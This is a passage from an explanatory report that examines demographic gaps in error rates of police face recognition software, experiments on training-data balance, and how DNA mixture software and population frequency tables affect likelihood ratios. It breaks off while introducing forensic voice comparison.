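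Part of the 200-fold gap comes from the database, which contains 94,115 East Asian women but 27,994 Eastern European women. The more people from someone's own group the database contains, the more chances there are of a false match. Dividing each rate by the size of the group, as NIST suggests, reduces the gap to about 60-fold. The same correction increases the West African gap from 19-fold to about 50-fold, because the database has 10,675 West African women.

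Comparing faces in pairs avoids the problem of group size. With one algorithm from the company Innovatrics, the chance of a false match was about 1 in 16,000 for two Polish men aged 20 to 35 and 1 in 72 for two Nigerian women over 65.

### The Police National Database software

The National Physical Laboratory tested the Police National Database's face recognition software, made by Cognitec, with 401 volunteers, who were mostly actors and extras, along with some police cadets under 18. The laboratory had photographed them in 2022 in the style of a custody photograph, with a police smartphone and with an ordinary camera, and they had also taken selfies. The balanced test database held about 180,000 custody photographs of some 116,000 people. It also held a picture of the volunteer in 3,513 searches, but not in another 3,914.

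When the volunteer was in the database and no threshold applied, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. It ranked the right person second in two of the other three, and in the last it could not process a Black man's selfie.

The results were much less even when the volunteer was not in the database. The table gives the true positive identification rate (TPIR) for everyone, then the FPIR for everyone and for particular groups:

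| Threshold | TPIR, all | FPIR, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

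At a setting of 0.8, searches for Black women who were not in the database returned a false candidate 9.9% of the time, compared with about 0.4% for Black men. An audit that compared only ethnic groups would have missed this difference. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, so the true rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%. Even so, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between Black women and Black men, or the gap between White people and Asian or Black people. The difference between Asian and Black people was not statistically significant.

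The FPIR also differed by age. At the same threshold, it was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over. NIST usually finds more false positives among elderly people, though the oldest group in its one-to-one tests starts at 65.

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) does not give the threshold police use, but it says that the software returns the true match in over 99% of searches at that threshold. The laboratory's table suggests that the threshold is therefore about 0.8 or lower. The Home Office also says that the software is more likely to wrongly return people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". Those circumstances include searches for people who are not in the database, and an officer with a picture of an unknown suspect cannot tell in advance whether the suspect is in it.

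### Why accurate software can have large gaps

The 99.9% success rate and the 9.9% error rate come from different kinds of search. When the right person is in the database, the software only has to score that person's picture higher than any other. If the right picture scores 0.95 and the closest look-alike scores 0.82, the search counts as a success. If the right picture is missing, the look-alike comes first with the same score of 0.82, and at a threshold of 0.8 the search returns a false candidate. The success rate in the first kind of search can therefore be almost perfect even for a group with many close look-alikes.

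The size of the database matters as well. Let FMR, the false match rate, be the chance that pictures of two different people score above the threshold. If the software compares the probe with each of N pictures separately, and the comparisons are independent, the formula that NIST uses is

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ

which is close to N × FMR when the result is small. Most false candidates belong to the same group as the person in the probe image, so for Black women N is roughly the 30,000 pictures of Black women in the test database. An FPIR of 9.9% then implies an FMR of about 1 in 300,000. Software that confuses two Black women only once in 300,000 comparisons sounds excellent, but it still produces a false candidate in one search out of ten.

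### What a higher threshold costs

A higher threshold costs some groups more true matches than others:

| Group | TPIR at 0.8 | TPIR at 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asian | 99.4% | 97.9% |
| White | 98.7% | 91.3% |
| Black | 99.2% | 86.9% |
| Black women | 99.4% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 98.9% | 83.0% |

At 0.9 the software missed about one Black man in six. Black men had very few false positives at 0.8, so they gained little from the move to 0.9. They also appear to have lost the most true matches, although the difference between Black men and Black women at 0.9 fell just short of statistical significance. False positives depend on the similarity scores for pictures of different people, while misses depend on the scores for pictures of the same person. The laboratory did not investigate why true matches scored lower for Black people, but underexposed photographs are one possibility.

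A missed match has little effect on the person in the probe image, who may well be the offender, but it can leave a crime unsolved. In this test, a threshold of 0.85 avoided most errors of both kinds, with a TPIR of 97.4% overall and 95.3% for Black men, and an FPIR of 1.2% for Black women. With poorer photographs, the same threshold may reject many more true matches.

### Who police search for

In retrospective search, a false positive mainly affects the person in the reference database, who may become a suspect. How often this happens to each group depends on the algorithm, who is in the database and whom police search for.

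NIST shows how these combine using a hypothetical database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women and 1 in 10 million between men, and women never match men. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is then about 20% for women and 0.8% for men, even though women are the minority in the database. If police search for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not in the database, they get about 200 false positives for women and 8 for men. If they instead search for 20 women and 1,980 men who are not in it, they get about 4 for women and 16 for men, so most of the false positives are men even though the algorithm is just as biased.

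The National Physical Laboratory's reweighting of its Cognitec results, described earlier for searches with no threshold, shows the same effect when a threshold applies. At 0.7, with probes in equal groups, in proportion to the population of England and Wales, or in proportion to police arrests, the top candidates in searches for people not in the database were:

| Mix of probe images | Searches returning a candidate | Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
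| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal groups | 34% | 37% | 12% | 20% | 19% | 8% | 4% |
| As in the census | 15% | 15% | 5% | 17% | 15% | 33% | 16% |
| As in arrests | 13% | 9% | 16% | 4% | 27% | 14% | 29% |

In 1,000 such searches with the equal mix, a Black woman would wrongly rank first about 126 times and a White man about 14 times. With the arrest mix, a Black woman would wrongly rank first about 12 times and a White man about 38 times.

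The laboratory is right that the mix of probes can matter more than bias in the algorithm, but that does not show that the software is unbiased. In the laboratory's figures, Black women account for only about 1% of arrests but 9% of the false candidates under the arrest mix, while White men account for 69% of arrests and 29% of the false candidates. An overseer who looked only at the totals might conclude that the software performed worst for White men, even though a search for a Black woman was far more likely to return a false candidate.

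### The same photographs with other software

The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from another company, Idemia, for a new national matching service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) used the same volunteers and nearly the same database as the Cognitec test, so almost any difference in the results must come from the software.

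Idemia's algorithm scored every true match at 3,981 or higher and every wrong candidate at 3,051 or lower. Any threshold between those two scores gave a true positive identification rate (TPIR) of 100% and a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0% for every group.

The laboratory also lowered the threshold until Idemia's algorithm made errors. With an overall FPIR of 10%, the rate was 15.6% for Black women and 7.8% for White men, a ratio of two to one. When Cognitec's software had a similar overall rate, 13.1%, the figures were 38.5% and 1.6%, a ratio of 24 to one. The choice of threshold therefore did not fully explain Idemia's advantage. At an overall FPIR of 5% or less, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups. Some gaps appeared when it set the threshold very high. With an overall TPIR of 95%, Idemia's algorithm found 90.2% of Black women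 and 95.3% of Black men.

A perfect score on 401 people does not prove the error rate is zero. If 5% of Black women had a look-alike above the threshold, a sample of 60 would still include none of those women about one time in twenty. The test could therefore have missed a small but real gap.

The laboratory had earlier tested NEC's NeoFace, which the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use, on the same images. It found no difference between groups in retrospective search, according to Science and Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*. Commercial software could therefore avoid large gaps. Cognitec told Biometric Update that upgrades since the tested version had significantly reduced bias, but the laboratory did not test the upgraded versions.

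### Live search on the street

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested the Corsight software that Essex Police uses. The test used recorded video of volunteers walking past police cameras in London and Cardiff, about ten times each, among ordinary crowds, which made it more realistic than a test with posed photographs. At a threshold of 55, which some forces have used, the software recognised the volunteers on 89% of their walks.

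At that threshold, a watchlist of 180,000 pictures produced only seven false alerts, involving three people. The published rates imply that one Black woman set off five of the seven, in about half of her walks. An average hides this burden on individuals, since a person who resembles someone on the watchlist may trigger alerts repeatedly.

At a threshold of 55, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups, but noted that there were too few false alerts to reveal one. At 50 there were 21 false alerts, and the difference was significant. Black women had a false alert on 2.67% of their walks, while White people had none. With a watchlist of 18,000, the laboratory estimated a rate of 0.27% for Black women, above the College of Policing's guideline of 0.1%, and judged the software not equitable at that setting. With a watchlist of 1,800, the estimate fell to 0.03%,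 and the laboratory judged the software equitable at the same threshold. A smaller watchlist reduces the number of people wrongly stopped but does not change the ratio between groups.

Official accounts of the test are more reassuring than its results. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) says that neither this study nor one by the University of Cambridge found evidence of disproportionate false identification. This fairly describes the laboratory's result at a threshold of 55, which the force has chosen, but not its result at 50. Science and Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* mentions that the laboratory considered 50 but gives findings only for 55 and 63.

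The two studies also differed on true matches. The Cambridge researchers found that the software was significantly better at recognising Black men than other groups, which would make a wanted Black man more likely to be caught than a wanted White man. The laboratory also measured a higher TPIR for Black men (94%) than for White men (86%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Conditions on the day may explain part of this difference. The TPIR ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus, and more Black volunteers came on the day with the higher rate.

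Thresholds do not carry over from one product to another, because each developer uses its own scale. Campaigners pointed out that Essex Police had promised a threshold of "0.6 or above" to keep false positives even between groups, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. That figure came from the laboratory's test of NEC's software, which Essex does not use.

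### Poor photographs, a larger database and human checks

Critics have faulted NIST for testing with photographs much better than those police often have. NIST replies that good photographs are enough to produce large gaps in false positives, and that poor ones may widen or narrow them depending on the algorithm. If so, bad cameras alone do not explain the gaps, and no one can predict the gaps for blurred images from a test on clear ones. The effect on true matches is clearer. The National Academies have noted that accuracy falls sharply when the photography is uncontrolled. The same concern applies to the laboratory's retrospective tests. Idemia's perfect result depended on a clear separation between the scores of true and false matches, which poor probe images could eliminate.

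The real database is also much larger than the test one, and is unlikely to be equally divided between groups. The Home Office says that police can search about 19 million custody images, roughly 100 times as many as in the test. If their mix matches the laboratory's arrest figures, they include about 190,000 pictures of Black women, six times as many as in the test, and 13 million of White men, over 400 times as many. Under NIST's formula, false positives at a given threshold would then be more common for both groups, but the increase would be much larger for White men. The balanced test may therefore understate how often false positives occur and overstate the gap between groups. Some search software does not follow the formula, so only a test on a database of realistic size and mix could show whether this is true.

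None of the laboratory's tests included the human review that follows a search. The Home Office says that reviewers must also look for other evidence before acting on a match. The FPIR therefore measures how often a wrong face reaches a reviewer, not how often police pursue the wrong person. The reviewer's task is difficult because the wrong faces on a candidate list are the ones in the whole database that the software scored as most similar to the probe.

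## Experiments that vary the training data

The tests above cannot show whether face matchers make more errors on some groups because developers trained them on too few pictures of those groups. To find out, researchers train the same model several times on different mixes of faces and compare the errors. Outsiders cannot retrain commercial products, so these experiments use academic models.

### How a face model learns to tell people apart

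The numerical template that a face model makes from a picture, also called an embedding, works like a position on the surface of a sphere. The similarity of two pictures is the cosine of the angle between their positions, which is 1 when the positions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles.

Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, describe a common training method, ArcFace. It gives each person in the training data a centre on the sphere. For a picture of person y, the model tries to minimise

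L = −log [ exp(s cos(θᵧ + m)) / (exp(s cos(θᵧ + m)) + Σ exp(s cos θ꜀)) ]

where θᵧ is the angle to the person's own centre, the sum covers everyone else's centres, s is a scaling constant and m is a margin that makes the task harder. L falls as the picture moves towards its own centre and away from the others. After training, the software no longer uses the centres and simply compares embeddings, usually of people who were not in the training data.

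The model therefore learns whichever details separate the people it was trained on. Suppose these are 9,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B. They form about 40 million pairs within A but only 0.5 million within B, so the model can do well overall while learning little about what distinguishes members of B from each other. It then places new people from B too close together on the sphere. Klare, Burge and colleagues (2012) gave the same reason in *Face Recognition Performance* for expecting a system trained mostly on White faces to do worse on Black ones.

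Slight crowding can cause many more false matches, because the threshold is at the far end of the range of scores. Suppose the scores for pairs of different people follow a bell curve, with the threshold four standard deviations above the average. About 1 in 32,000 of these comparisons is then a false match. If another group's average is half a standard deviation higher, its rate is about 1 in 4,300, or seven times as high. If the averages are equal but the other group's curve is 10% wider, its rate is more than four times as high.

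### Retraining on different mixes

Klare and colleagues used police photographs from Pinellas County, Florida. They trained one algorithm on up to 8,000 people from a single group, with two pictures of each, and another version on an equal mix of groups. They then measured how often each version recognised two pictures of the same person, at a threshold where 0.1% of comparisons between different people were false matches:

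| Training data | Black faces | White faces | Gap, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White only | 75.4% | 84.5% | 9.1 |
| Equal mix | 78.4% | 83.0% | 4.6 |
| Black only | 80.2% | 81.0% | 0.8 |

The equal mix did not give the smallest gap. Klare and colleagues also tried two algorithms that do not use training data, and both did worse on Black faces, by 5.2 and 2.1 points. They concluded that Black faces are inherently harder to recognise. The result shows that training data are not the only cause of the gap, but the remaining cause could be the faces themselves or the way cameras record them. Training only on women did not improve recognition of women. The algorithm recognised 71.5% of them after that training and 73.0% after training on both sexes.

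Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, tried 89 mixes. Each contained 5,000 people with 18 pictures apiece, from a dataset that sorts faces into four broad racial categories. The researchers tested each model on 6,000 pairs of pictures per category, asking whether the two pictures showed the same person. They measured bias as the variance of the four accuracies, which is zero when all are equal. These are some of their ArcFace results:

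| Training mix | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Mean | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caucasian only | 66.5% | 73.1% | 84.2% | 76.9% | 75.2% | 40.9 |
| Equal | 71.7% | 71.7% | 80.7% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 13.5 |
| African only | 78.9% | 71.1% | 77.3% | 76.7% | 76.0% | 8.8 |
| 30% African, the rest equal | 73.0% | 71.8% | 79.3% | 75.2% | 74.8% | 8.2 |
| 25% African, 75% Asian | 71.5% | 70.2% | 72.1% | 70.4% | 71.0% | 0.6 |

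The last mix has the lowest variance of all 89 because it makes the model worse for everyone. Compared with the equal mix, accuracy on Caucasian faces fell by almost nine points and accuracy on African faces did not improve. The advantage of the 30% mix may be partly luck, since a nearly identical mix with 28% African faces had a variance of 12.2. The contrast between African-only and Caucasian-only training is more reliable, since it also appeared in a larger experiment that the researchers repeated five times.

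Equal numbers also do not guarantee equally useful data. A model trained only on Asian faces recognised Asian faces less accurately (66.0%) than one trained only on Caucasian faces did (73.1%). Gwilliam and colleagues noticed that Asian and Indian faces filled more of the picture in the training data than in the test data, which may have contributed. They also found that adding pictures of people already in the dataset nearly always improved accuracy more than adding as many pictures of new people. A developer who reports only the number of people from each group therefore leaves out relevant details, such as how many pictures there are of each person and how much of the picture each face fills.

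Neither experiment directly compared false match rates between groups, although a false match is the error that matters most to someone in a police database. Klare and colleagues set a separate threshold for each group so that all had the same false match rate, and Gwilliam and colleagues combined misses and false matches into one accuracy figure. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, the report on NIST's 2019 tests, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) criticise academic studies for fixing the false positive rate instead of the threshold, because this hides differences in false positives between groups.

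### Newer balanced and synthetic datasets

Linghu and colleagues did use a single threshold for everyone. They trained models on a balanced set of 1.3 million pictures of more than 28,000 people, and found that balance alone did not produce the fairest model. Balancing can bring the groups' average scores closer, but false matches come from the extreme scores. They reduced the gaps between groups further by also training the model to separate each picture from the ten most similar pictures of other people in the same group. This supports the crowding explanation, because the improvement came from separating look-alikes rather than from changing the mix of training pictures.

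Another approach is to train models on synthetic faces, which in principle can supply any number of people from any group. So far this has not removed the racial gap in accuracy. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), a review of synthetic datasets, found that models were most accurate on Caucasian faces whichever dataset they were trained on. With the best synthetic set, VariFace, accuracy was 95.9% for Caucasian faces, 93.6% for African, 93.3% for Indian and 91.8% for Asian. *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation* (2025) reports a larger racial gap after training on synthetic faces than after training on real ones.

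One reason is that the generators learn from skewed collections of real faces. In *SynthFaces*, Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026) set their generator to produce equal numbers of faces from every group, and found that faces from groups that were rare in its training data looked too similar. They had to discard many of these near-duplicates, which made the dataset less balanced.

They then trained a face matcher on 500,000 of their synthetic pictures. To measure its fairness, they divided the miss rate of the worst-off racial group by the overall miss rate, so 1 means parity. The ratio averaged 1.10 over five standard tests, compared with 1.28 and 1.53 for models trained on two other synthetic sets. But the new model's average accuracy was 76.4%, against 88.4% and 93.5% for the others, and a ratio like this makes inaccurate models look fairer. If a model misses 80% of true matches overall,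 for example, no group's ratio can exceed 1.25, because no group's miss rate can exceed 100%. The three models were also trained on different amounts of data, and not all had the same network design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of balance.

### Algorithms developed in China

NIST's 2019 data provide a natural experiment on false positives. Grother and colleagues ran the same photographs, from applications for US immigration benefits, through 126 algorithms. Many had their lowest false match rates for Eastern Europeans and their highest for East Asians. When one algorithm compared photographs of different people of the same sex and country, its false match rate was 0.0046% for Poles and 0.24% for Vietnamese people, about 50 times as high. But some algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for White faces.

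Since every algorithm received the same pictures, neither lighting nor any natural resemblance between East Asian faces can fully explain the usual gap. The most likely explanation is that Chinese developers trained on more East Asian faces. An older comparison, *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms*, similarly found that Western algorithms did better on White faces and East Asian algorithms did better on East Asian faces.

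This is good evidence that developers can change which group has the most false matches, but weaker evidence that training data alone are responsible. A developer's location is only a rough guide to its data, and the algorithms may also differ in design. NIST did not train any of the algorithms or investigate what caused the gaps.

### Other possible causes

**Lighting.** *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022) reports more false matches when both pictures are too dark or both too bright, because badly exposed skin shows less detail. Only 24% of the pictures of African-American men and 28% of the pictures of African-American women fell within the recommended brightness range. Lighting also affects missed matches. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (2025) compared the scores of Caucasian and African-American women when both pictures showed the same person. Selecting pairs with similar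 patterns of brightness reduced the gap between the two groups' scores by 36% to 58%. A better camera could therefore remove part of the gap without retraining.

**Skin tone.** According to Gwilliam and colleagues, a test of whether darker skin leads to more false matches, even in well-lit pictures, found no evidence that it does. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes the test, which used only pictures of African-American men to avoid confusing skin tone with other differences between groups. Three observers rated the men's skin tone, and the researchers compared the pairs of pictures most likely to cause false matches with typical pairs.

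**Hair, make-up and face size.** Hairstyles can cover different amounts of the face, and *Exploring Causes* warns that they complicate comparisons between racial groups. Klare and colleagues suggested that make-up makes pictures of the same woman less alike. They thought face size was unlikely to explain the gap between the sexes, because the average distance between the eyes was 108 pixels for women and 110 for men. Gwilliam and colleagues cite other research in which this gap remained after researchers balanced the data.

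**Image quality and age.** In NIST's tests, American police photographs gave the fewest misses for Black people, while lower-quality border photographs generally gave more misses for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. Grother and colleagues attribute the difference to image quality, but add that the police result might instead reflect the time between the two photographs, since ageing strongly affects misses. Age also matters in training. Klare and colleagues' algorithm recognised 81.5% of people aged 18 to 30 after training on all ages equally, and 83.3% after training on that age group alone. A comparison of ethnic groups can therefore be misleading if one group is younger or has older photographs on file.

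**Model design.** In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) did 355 training runs, using 29 network designs with various settings, on two datasets balanced between men and women. For each picture, they counted how many pictures of other people the model placed closer to it than a picture of the same person, then compared the averages for men and women. Among reasonably accurate models, the correlation between the overall error rate and the gap between men and women was only 0.11 on one dataset and 0.29 on the other, so choosing the most accurate model does not guarantee a fair one.

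Dooley and colleagues conclude that bias is inherent in the network designs. Gwilliam and colleagues instead call data "clearly the determining factor", because their four training methods gave similar results on the same mix of faces. But all four methods used the same type of network, so they could not have detected the effect that Dooley and colleagues found. Dooley and colleagues did not vary the balance of the data, and their main results concern gender, so the effect of design could be larger or smaller for race.

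### When a model exaggerates its data

Bias amplification occurs when a model's output is more skewed than its training data. This is a different problem from having too few examples of a group. Suppose 60% of the crimes in the training data come from district A. A model that always names the more likely district will choose A every time. A then makes up 100% of the output but only 60% of the data, an amplification of 40 percentage points. This happens inside the model, before any patrols add new records.

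With more than two groups, one can measure the skew of the data and of the output separately and take the difference. Karpukhin and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence from an even split,

D = Σ pᵢ log(K pᵢ)

where K is the number of groups and pᵢ is the share of group i. D is 0 when all the groups are equal. For four groups, a split of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% gives about 0.45.

D, averaged over age, race and gender, was between 0.45 and 0.58 for three collections of real faces. It rose to 0.75 when the researchers generated new faces with a simple statistical method, using embeddings mostly from those collections. Part of the increase may come from the software that labelled the faces, which could make more mistakes on artificial ones. Even so, a developer who adds synthetic faces to fix a skewed dataset could make the skew worse. The generator that Karpukhin and colleagues built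 to produce equal groups reduced D to 0.05.

### How much better data can help

In both retraining experiments, replacing all-White training data with an equal mix roughly halved the gap. It fell from 9.1 to 4.6 points in Klare and colleagues' study, and from 17.7 to 9.0 points between the best and worst groups in Gwilliam and colleagues'. The improvement is likely to be smaller when the data are already partly mixed. Adding more faces from the worst-served group can reduce the gap further, but sometimes makes the system work less well for other groups. Lighting, image quality and model design can each cause a gap that balancing the number of faces from each group will not remove.

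The effect on false positives could be larger or smaller than half, because a small change in crowding can change the false match rate severalfold. Only Cognitec could test how much of the gap in the Police National Database software would disappear with better training data. Until a developer publishes such a test, each group's error rates at the threshold police use are much better evidence than a promise that the training data are balanced.

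## Validation of DNA, voice and gunshot tools

DNA software looks up how common each genetic variant is in a reference group, which may contain only 100 or 200 people. A poorly chosen group can make the evidence look stronger than it is.

A forensic DNA profile lists the variants, or alleles, that a person has at about 20 sites where people differ a lot. Everyone has two alleles at each site, one from each parent. Suppose a stain and a suspect both have alleles A and B at one site. If the suspect left the stain, the match is certain, laboratory errors aside. If an unrelated person left it, the probability of a match is the share of people who have both A and B. This share is 2pq, where p and q are the frequencies of A and B, and the 2 accounts for the fact that either parent could have passed on A.

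If each variant has a frequency of 5%, the probability is 2 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.005 and the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.005 = 200. At 20% each, the probability is 0.08 and the ratio is 12.5. The sites are roughly independent, so the software multiplies their ratios. Three such sites give a combined ratio of 8,000,000 at 5% and about 1,950 at 20%. If the table lists 5% when the true figure is 20%, the result for three sites overstates the evidence about 4,000-fold.

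### Groups missing from the tables

Honduras has nine Indigenous and Afro-descendant groups, and until recently five of them had no forensic frequency data, so analysts used figures for the mixed-ancestry (mestizo) population. *Population Genetic Data for 23 STR Loci of the Pech Ethnic Group* (Zuniga, Molina and colleagues, 2026) filled one of these gaps with data from 100 Pech people. At one DNA site, a single variant had a frequency of 69%, compared with 10% to 17% in European data. If someone has two copies of that variant, the likelihood ratio for a match at that site is about 2 using the Pech figure, but between 35 and 100 using the European ones.

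The effect on a complete profile was smaller. For a simulated Pech profile, the chance of a match with an unrelated person was 1 in 650 trillion using Pech data. A generic "Hispanic" database made the profile look 14 times rarer, and the mestizo data made it look 4 times rarer. As Zuniga and colleagues say, all of these figures are very strong evidence of identity. A 14-fold error matters much more when a stain gives only a partial profile or contains several people's DNA.

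### The correction for shared ancestry

Laboratories do not normally rely on the simple formula. Members of a small community share ancestors, so finding a variant in the suspect makes it likelier that others in the community have it too. According to NIST's *theta correction* entry in a forensic glossary, Balding and Nichols first described the usual adjustment in 1994. The National Research Council's *The Evaluation of Forensic DNA Evidence* (1996) worked out procedures for the United States. For a person with two different variants, the match probability becomes

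2[θ + (1 − θ)p][θ + (1 − θ)q] / [(1 + θ)(1 + 2θ)]

where θ measures how much more alike members of a subgroup are than members of the whole population. When θ is 0, this is just 2pq. The ratios in the example change as follows:

| Frequency of each variant | θ | Ratio, one site | Ratio, three sites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0 | 200 | 8,000,000 |
| 5% | 0.01 | 145 | 3,100,000 |
| 5% | 0.03 | 89 | 695,000 |
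| 20% | 0 | 12.5 | 1,950 |

The correction helps, but if the true frequencies are 20%, even a θ of 0.03 leaves the evidence overstated about 350-fold. This example is extreme, because a θ of 0.03 allows for communities whose frequency typically differs from a 5% average by about 4 percentage points, and here the difference is 15. The correction covers ordinary variation between subgroups, but it can't make up for using the wrong table for a very distinct group.

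With a full profile from one person, the choice of θ rarely matters. *Population Genetic Data for 23 STR Loci of the Maya Chortí*, a study of another Honduran group, reports that increasing θ from 0 to 0.03 raised the estimated probability of a chance match about 20,000-fold, but only to about 1 in 4 quintillion. Honduran laboratories use 0.01 for everyone. Zuniga and colleagues suggest 0.03 when a person's ethnicity is unknown, slightly below the difference of 0.038 they measured between the Pech and mestizo populations.

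The correction also does not account for close relatives. *A Fast-Fourier-Transform-Based Dynamic Likelihood Ratio Framework for Controlling False Positives* quotes European guidelines that put the chance of a match at roughly 1 in a trillion for strangers and 1 in 100,000 for full siblings. If a suspect's brother could have left the stain, the laboratory needs to calculate a separate likelihood ratio for him.

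### How the software handles mixtures

Modern tests can pick up DNA from a few skin cells, so a swab from a door handle often contains several people's DNA. *When algorithms testify* names STRmix and TrueAllele as the most widely used programs for these mixtures. They work broadly like this:

1. An analyst examines the variants in the sample, estimates how many people contributed, and sets two competing hypotheses, usually that the suspect contributed or that an unknown person did instead.
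2. The software works out which combinations of people's variants could have produced the result. Simpler programs consider only whether each variant is present. Others also use the strength of its signal, which depends on how much DNA each person left.
3. The software calculates the probability of the result under each hypothesis, using the frequency table for anyone unknown, and divides one by the other.

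Suppose a two-person stain shows variants A, B and C at one site, with no variant missing. The victim has A and B, and the suspect has B and C. The other contributor must have C, but their second variant could be A or B, which the victim also has, or another C. If p, q and r are the frequencies of A, B and C, the probability that a random person fits is r² + 2pr + 2qr. When each variant has a frequency of 5%, this probability is 0.0125, which gives a likelihood ratio of 80. At 20%, it is 0.20, which gives a ratio of 5. Over three such sites, the ratios are 512,000 and 125, so about 1 unrelated person in 125 would fit by chance if the variants are common.

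### False inclusions and genetic diversity

Flores, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Decreased accuracy of forensic DNA mixture analysis*, tested how accuracy varies across 83 human groups. They measured each group's genetic diversity, the chance that two variants drawn at random from the same site are different, which ranged from 0.67 to 0.80. For each group, they simulated mixtures of two to six people. For each mixture size, they ran 100,000 tests in which the person of interest had contributed and 100,000 in which that person had not. They counted a likelihood ratio above 1 for a non-contributor as a false inclusion.

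Groups with lower genetic diversity had more false inclusions, even though the software used the right frequency table for each group. With three or more contributors, the correlation between diversity and the false inclusion rate was between −0.82 and −0.91. In the worst group, the rate was about 1 in 6,700 for three-person mixtures and almost 1 in 100 for six-person mixtures. Two-person mixtures produced no false inclusions in 82 of the 83 groups.

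Flores and colleagues emphasise that 36 groups had a false inclusion rate of at least 1 in 100,000 for three-person mixtures. The correlation is much better evidence than this count. Their other figures imply that 19 of the 36 groups had exactly one false inclusion in 100,000 tests, so a second run could easily give a different count.

A second experiment, with 26 of the groups, deliberately used the wrong table. False inclusions became more common as the reference group became genetically more distant from the group being tested, and also when it was more diverse. A more suitable table would therefore remove some errors, but not those caused by low diversity itself. A single table also cannot suit every contributor to a mixture if their backgrounds differ. For such mixtures, *Evaluating DNA Mixtures with Contributors from Different Populations Using Probabilistic Genotyping* (2022) considers,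 among other options, reporting the lowest ratio from any of the plausible populations.

These rates do not estimate how often laboratories implicate the wrong person. Some simplifications probably made them too low, because the software knew the profile of every contributor except the person of interest, no variants were missing from the samples, and the simulated people had no extra shared ancestry. Other choices probably made the rates too high. The rates count ratios barely above 1, which are very weak evidence, though the trend persisted at stricter cut-offs. The simulations also set θ to 0 in the calculation and used 13 sites, compared with 23 in the kit that Zuniga and colleagues used. Flores and colleagues tested only one program, Forensim, which ignores signal strength. They expect similar trends in other software, but their results do not show the error rate of STRmix or TrueAllele.

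Relatives pose a bigger problem in DNA mixtures than in single profiles. In laboratory-made mixtures of three close relatives, *Probabilistic Genotyping of Single Cell Replicates from Mixtures Involving First-Degree Relatives* reports likelihood ratios from 100,000 to 10 trillion in favour of relatives who had not contributed. Entering one known contributor in the software reduced these errors, but in some mixtures it also greatly weakened the evidence for actual contributors.

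### What DNA validation leaves out

A laboratory validates its software by running it on samples from known contributors. This can show how often the software includes a non-contributor or misses a contributor in samples like those tested. *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), a review for NIST, uses the term "factor space" for the conditions that affect the result, including the number of contributors, their shares of the DNA, the DNA's quality, and how many genetic variants the contributors have in common. Good results on two-person mixtures with plenty of DNA are weak evidence that the software will be accurate on a faint trace from five people.

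The number of contributors to a DNA mixture gets the most attention. In a letter defending its TrueAllele software, Cybergenetics says eight peer-reviewed studies cover mixtures of 2 to 10 unknown people. It also says it gave a US presidential advisory council 34 validation studies, 14 of which addressed false inclusions. But a test with ten contributors from genetically diverse groups would not establish how the software performs on three people from a less diverse group.

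Butler and colleagues concluded that public validation data lack the detail an outsider needs to judge reliability. They declined several laboratories' offers to show them unpublished studies in private, because everyone else would then have had to trust NIST instead of the laboratory. They also found that proficiency tests, which check analysts' work, consist mainly of single-person samples and simple two-person mixtures. Different laboratories can reach widely different results on the same complex mixture, and there is no single true ratio to compare them with. Even so, Butler and colleagues consider this type of software the best available tool for mixtures.

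Flores and colleagues note that access to source code varies greatly between programs. An expert who can read the code can check that it performs the calculation its maker describes, and may find faults that appear only in combinations nobody tested. But the expert needs test samples and population data, rather than code, to determine how often the program includes innocent people from a particular group and whether the frequency table suits the case.

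A correct ratio can also mislead, because it concerns whose DNA is in the sample, not how it got there. Butler and colleagues point out that a large bloodstain and a swab from a light switch may produce very similar ratios.

### Voices and the relevant population

Forensic voice comparison uses the same kind of ratio, but voices have no short list of variants to count. An examiner may measure features of the sound, listen to pronunciation, or use software that scores two recordings for similarity. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) explains that a feature the two recordings share is weak evidence if it is common in the relevant population, meaning the people who might have been speaking if the suspect was not.

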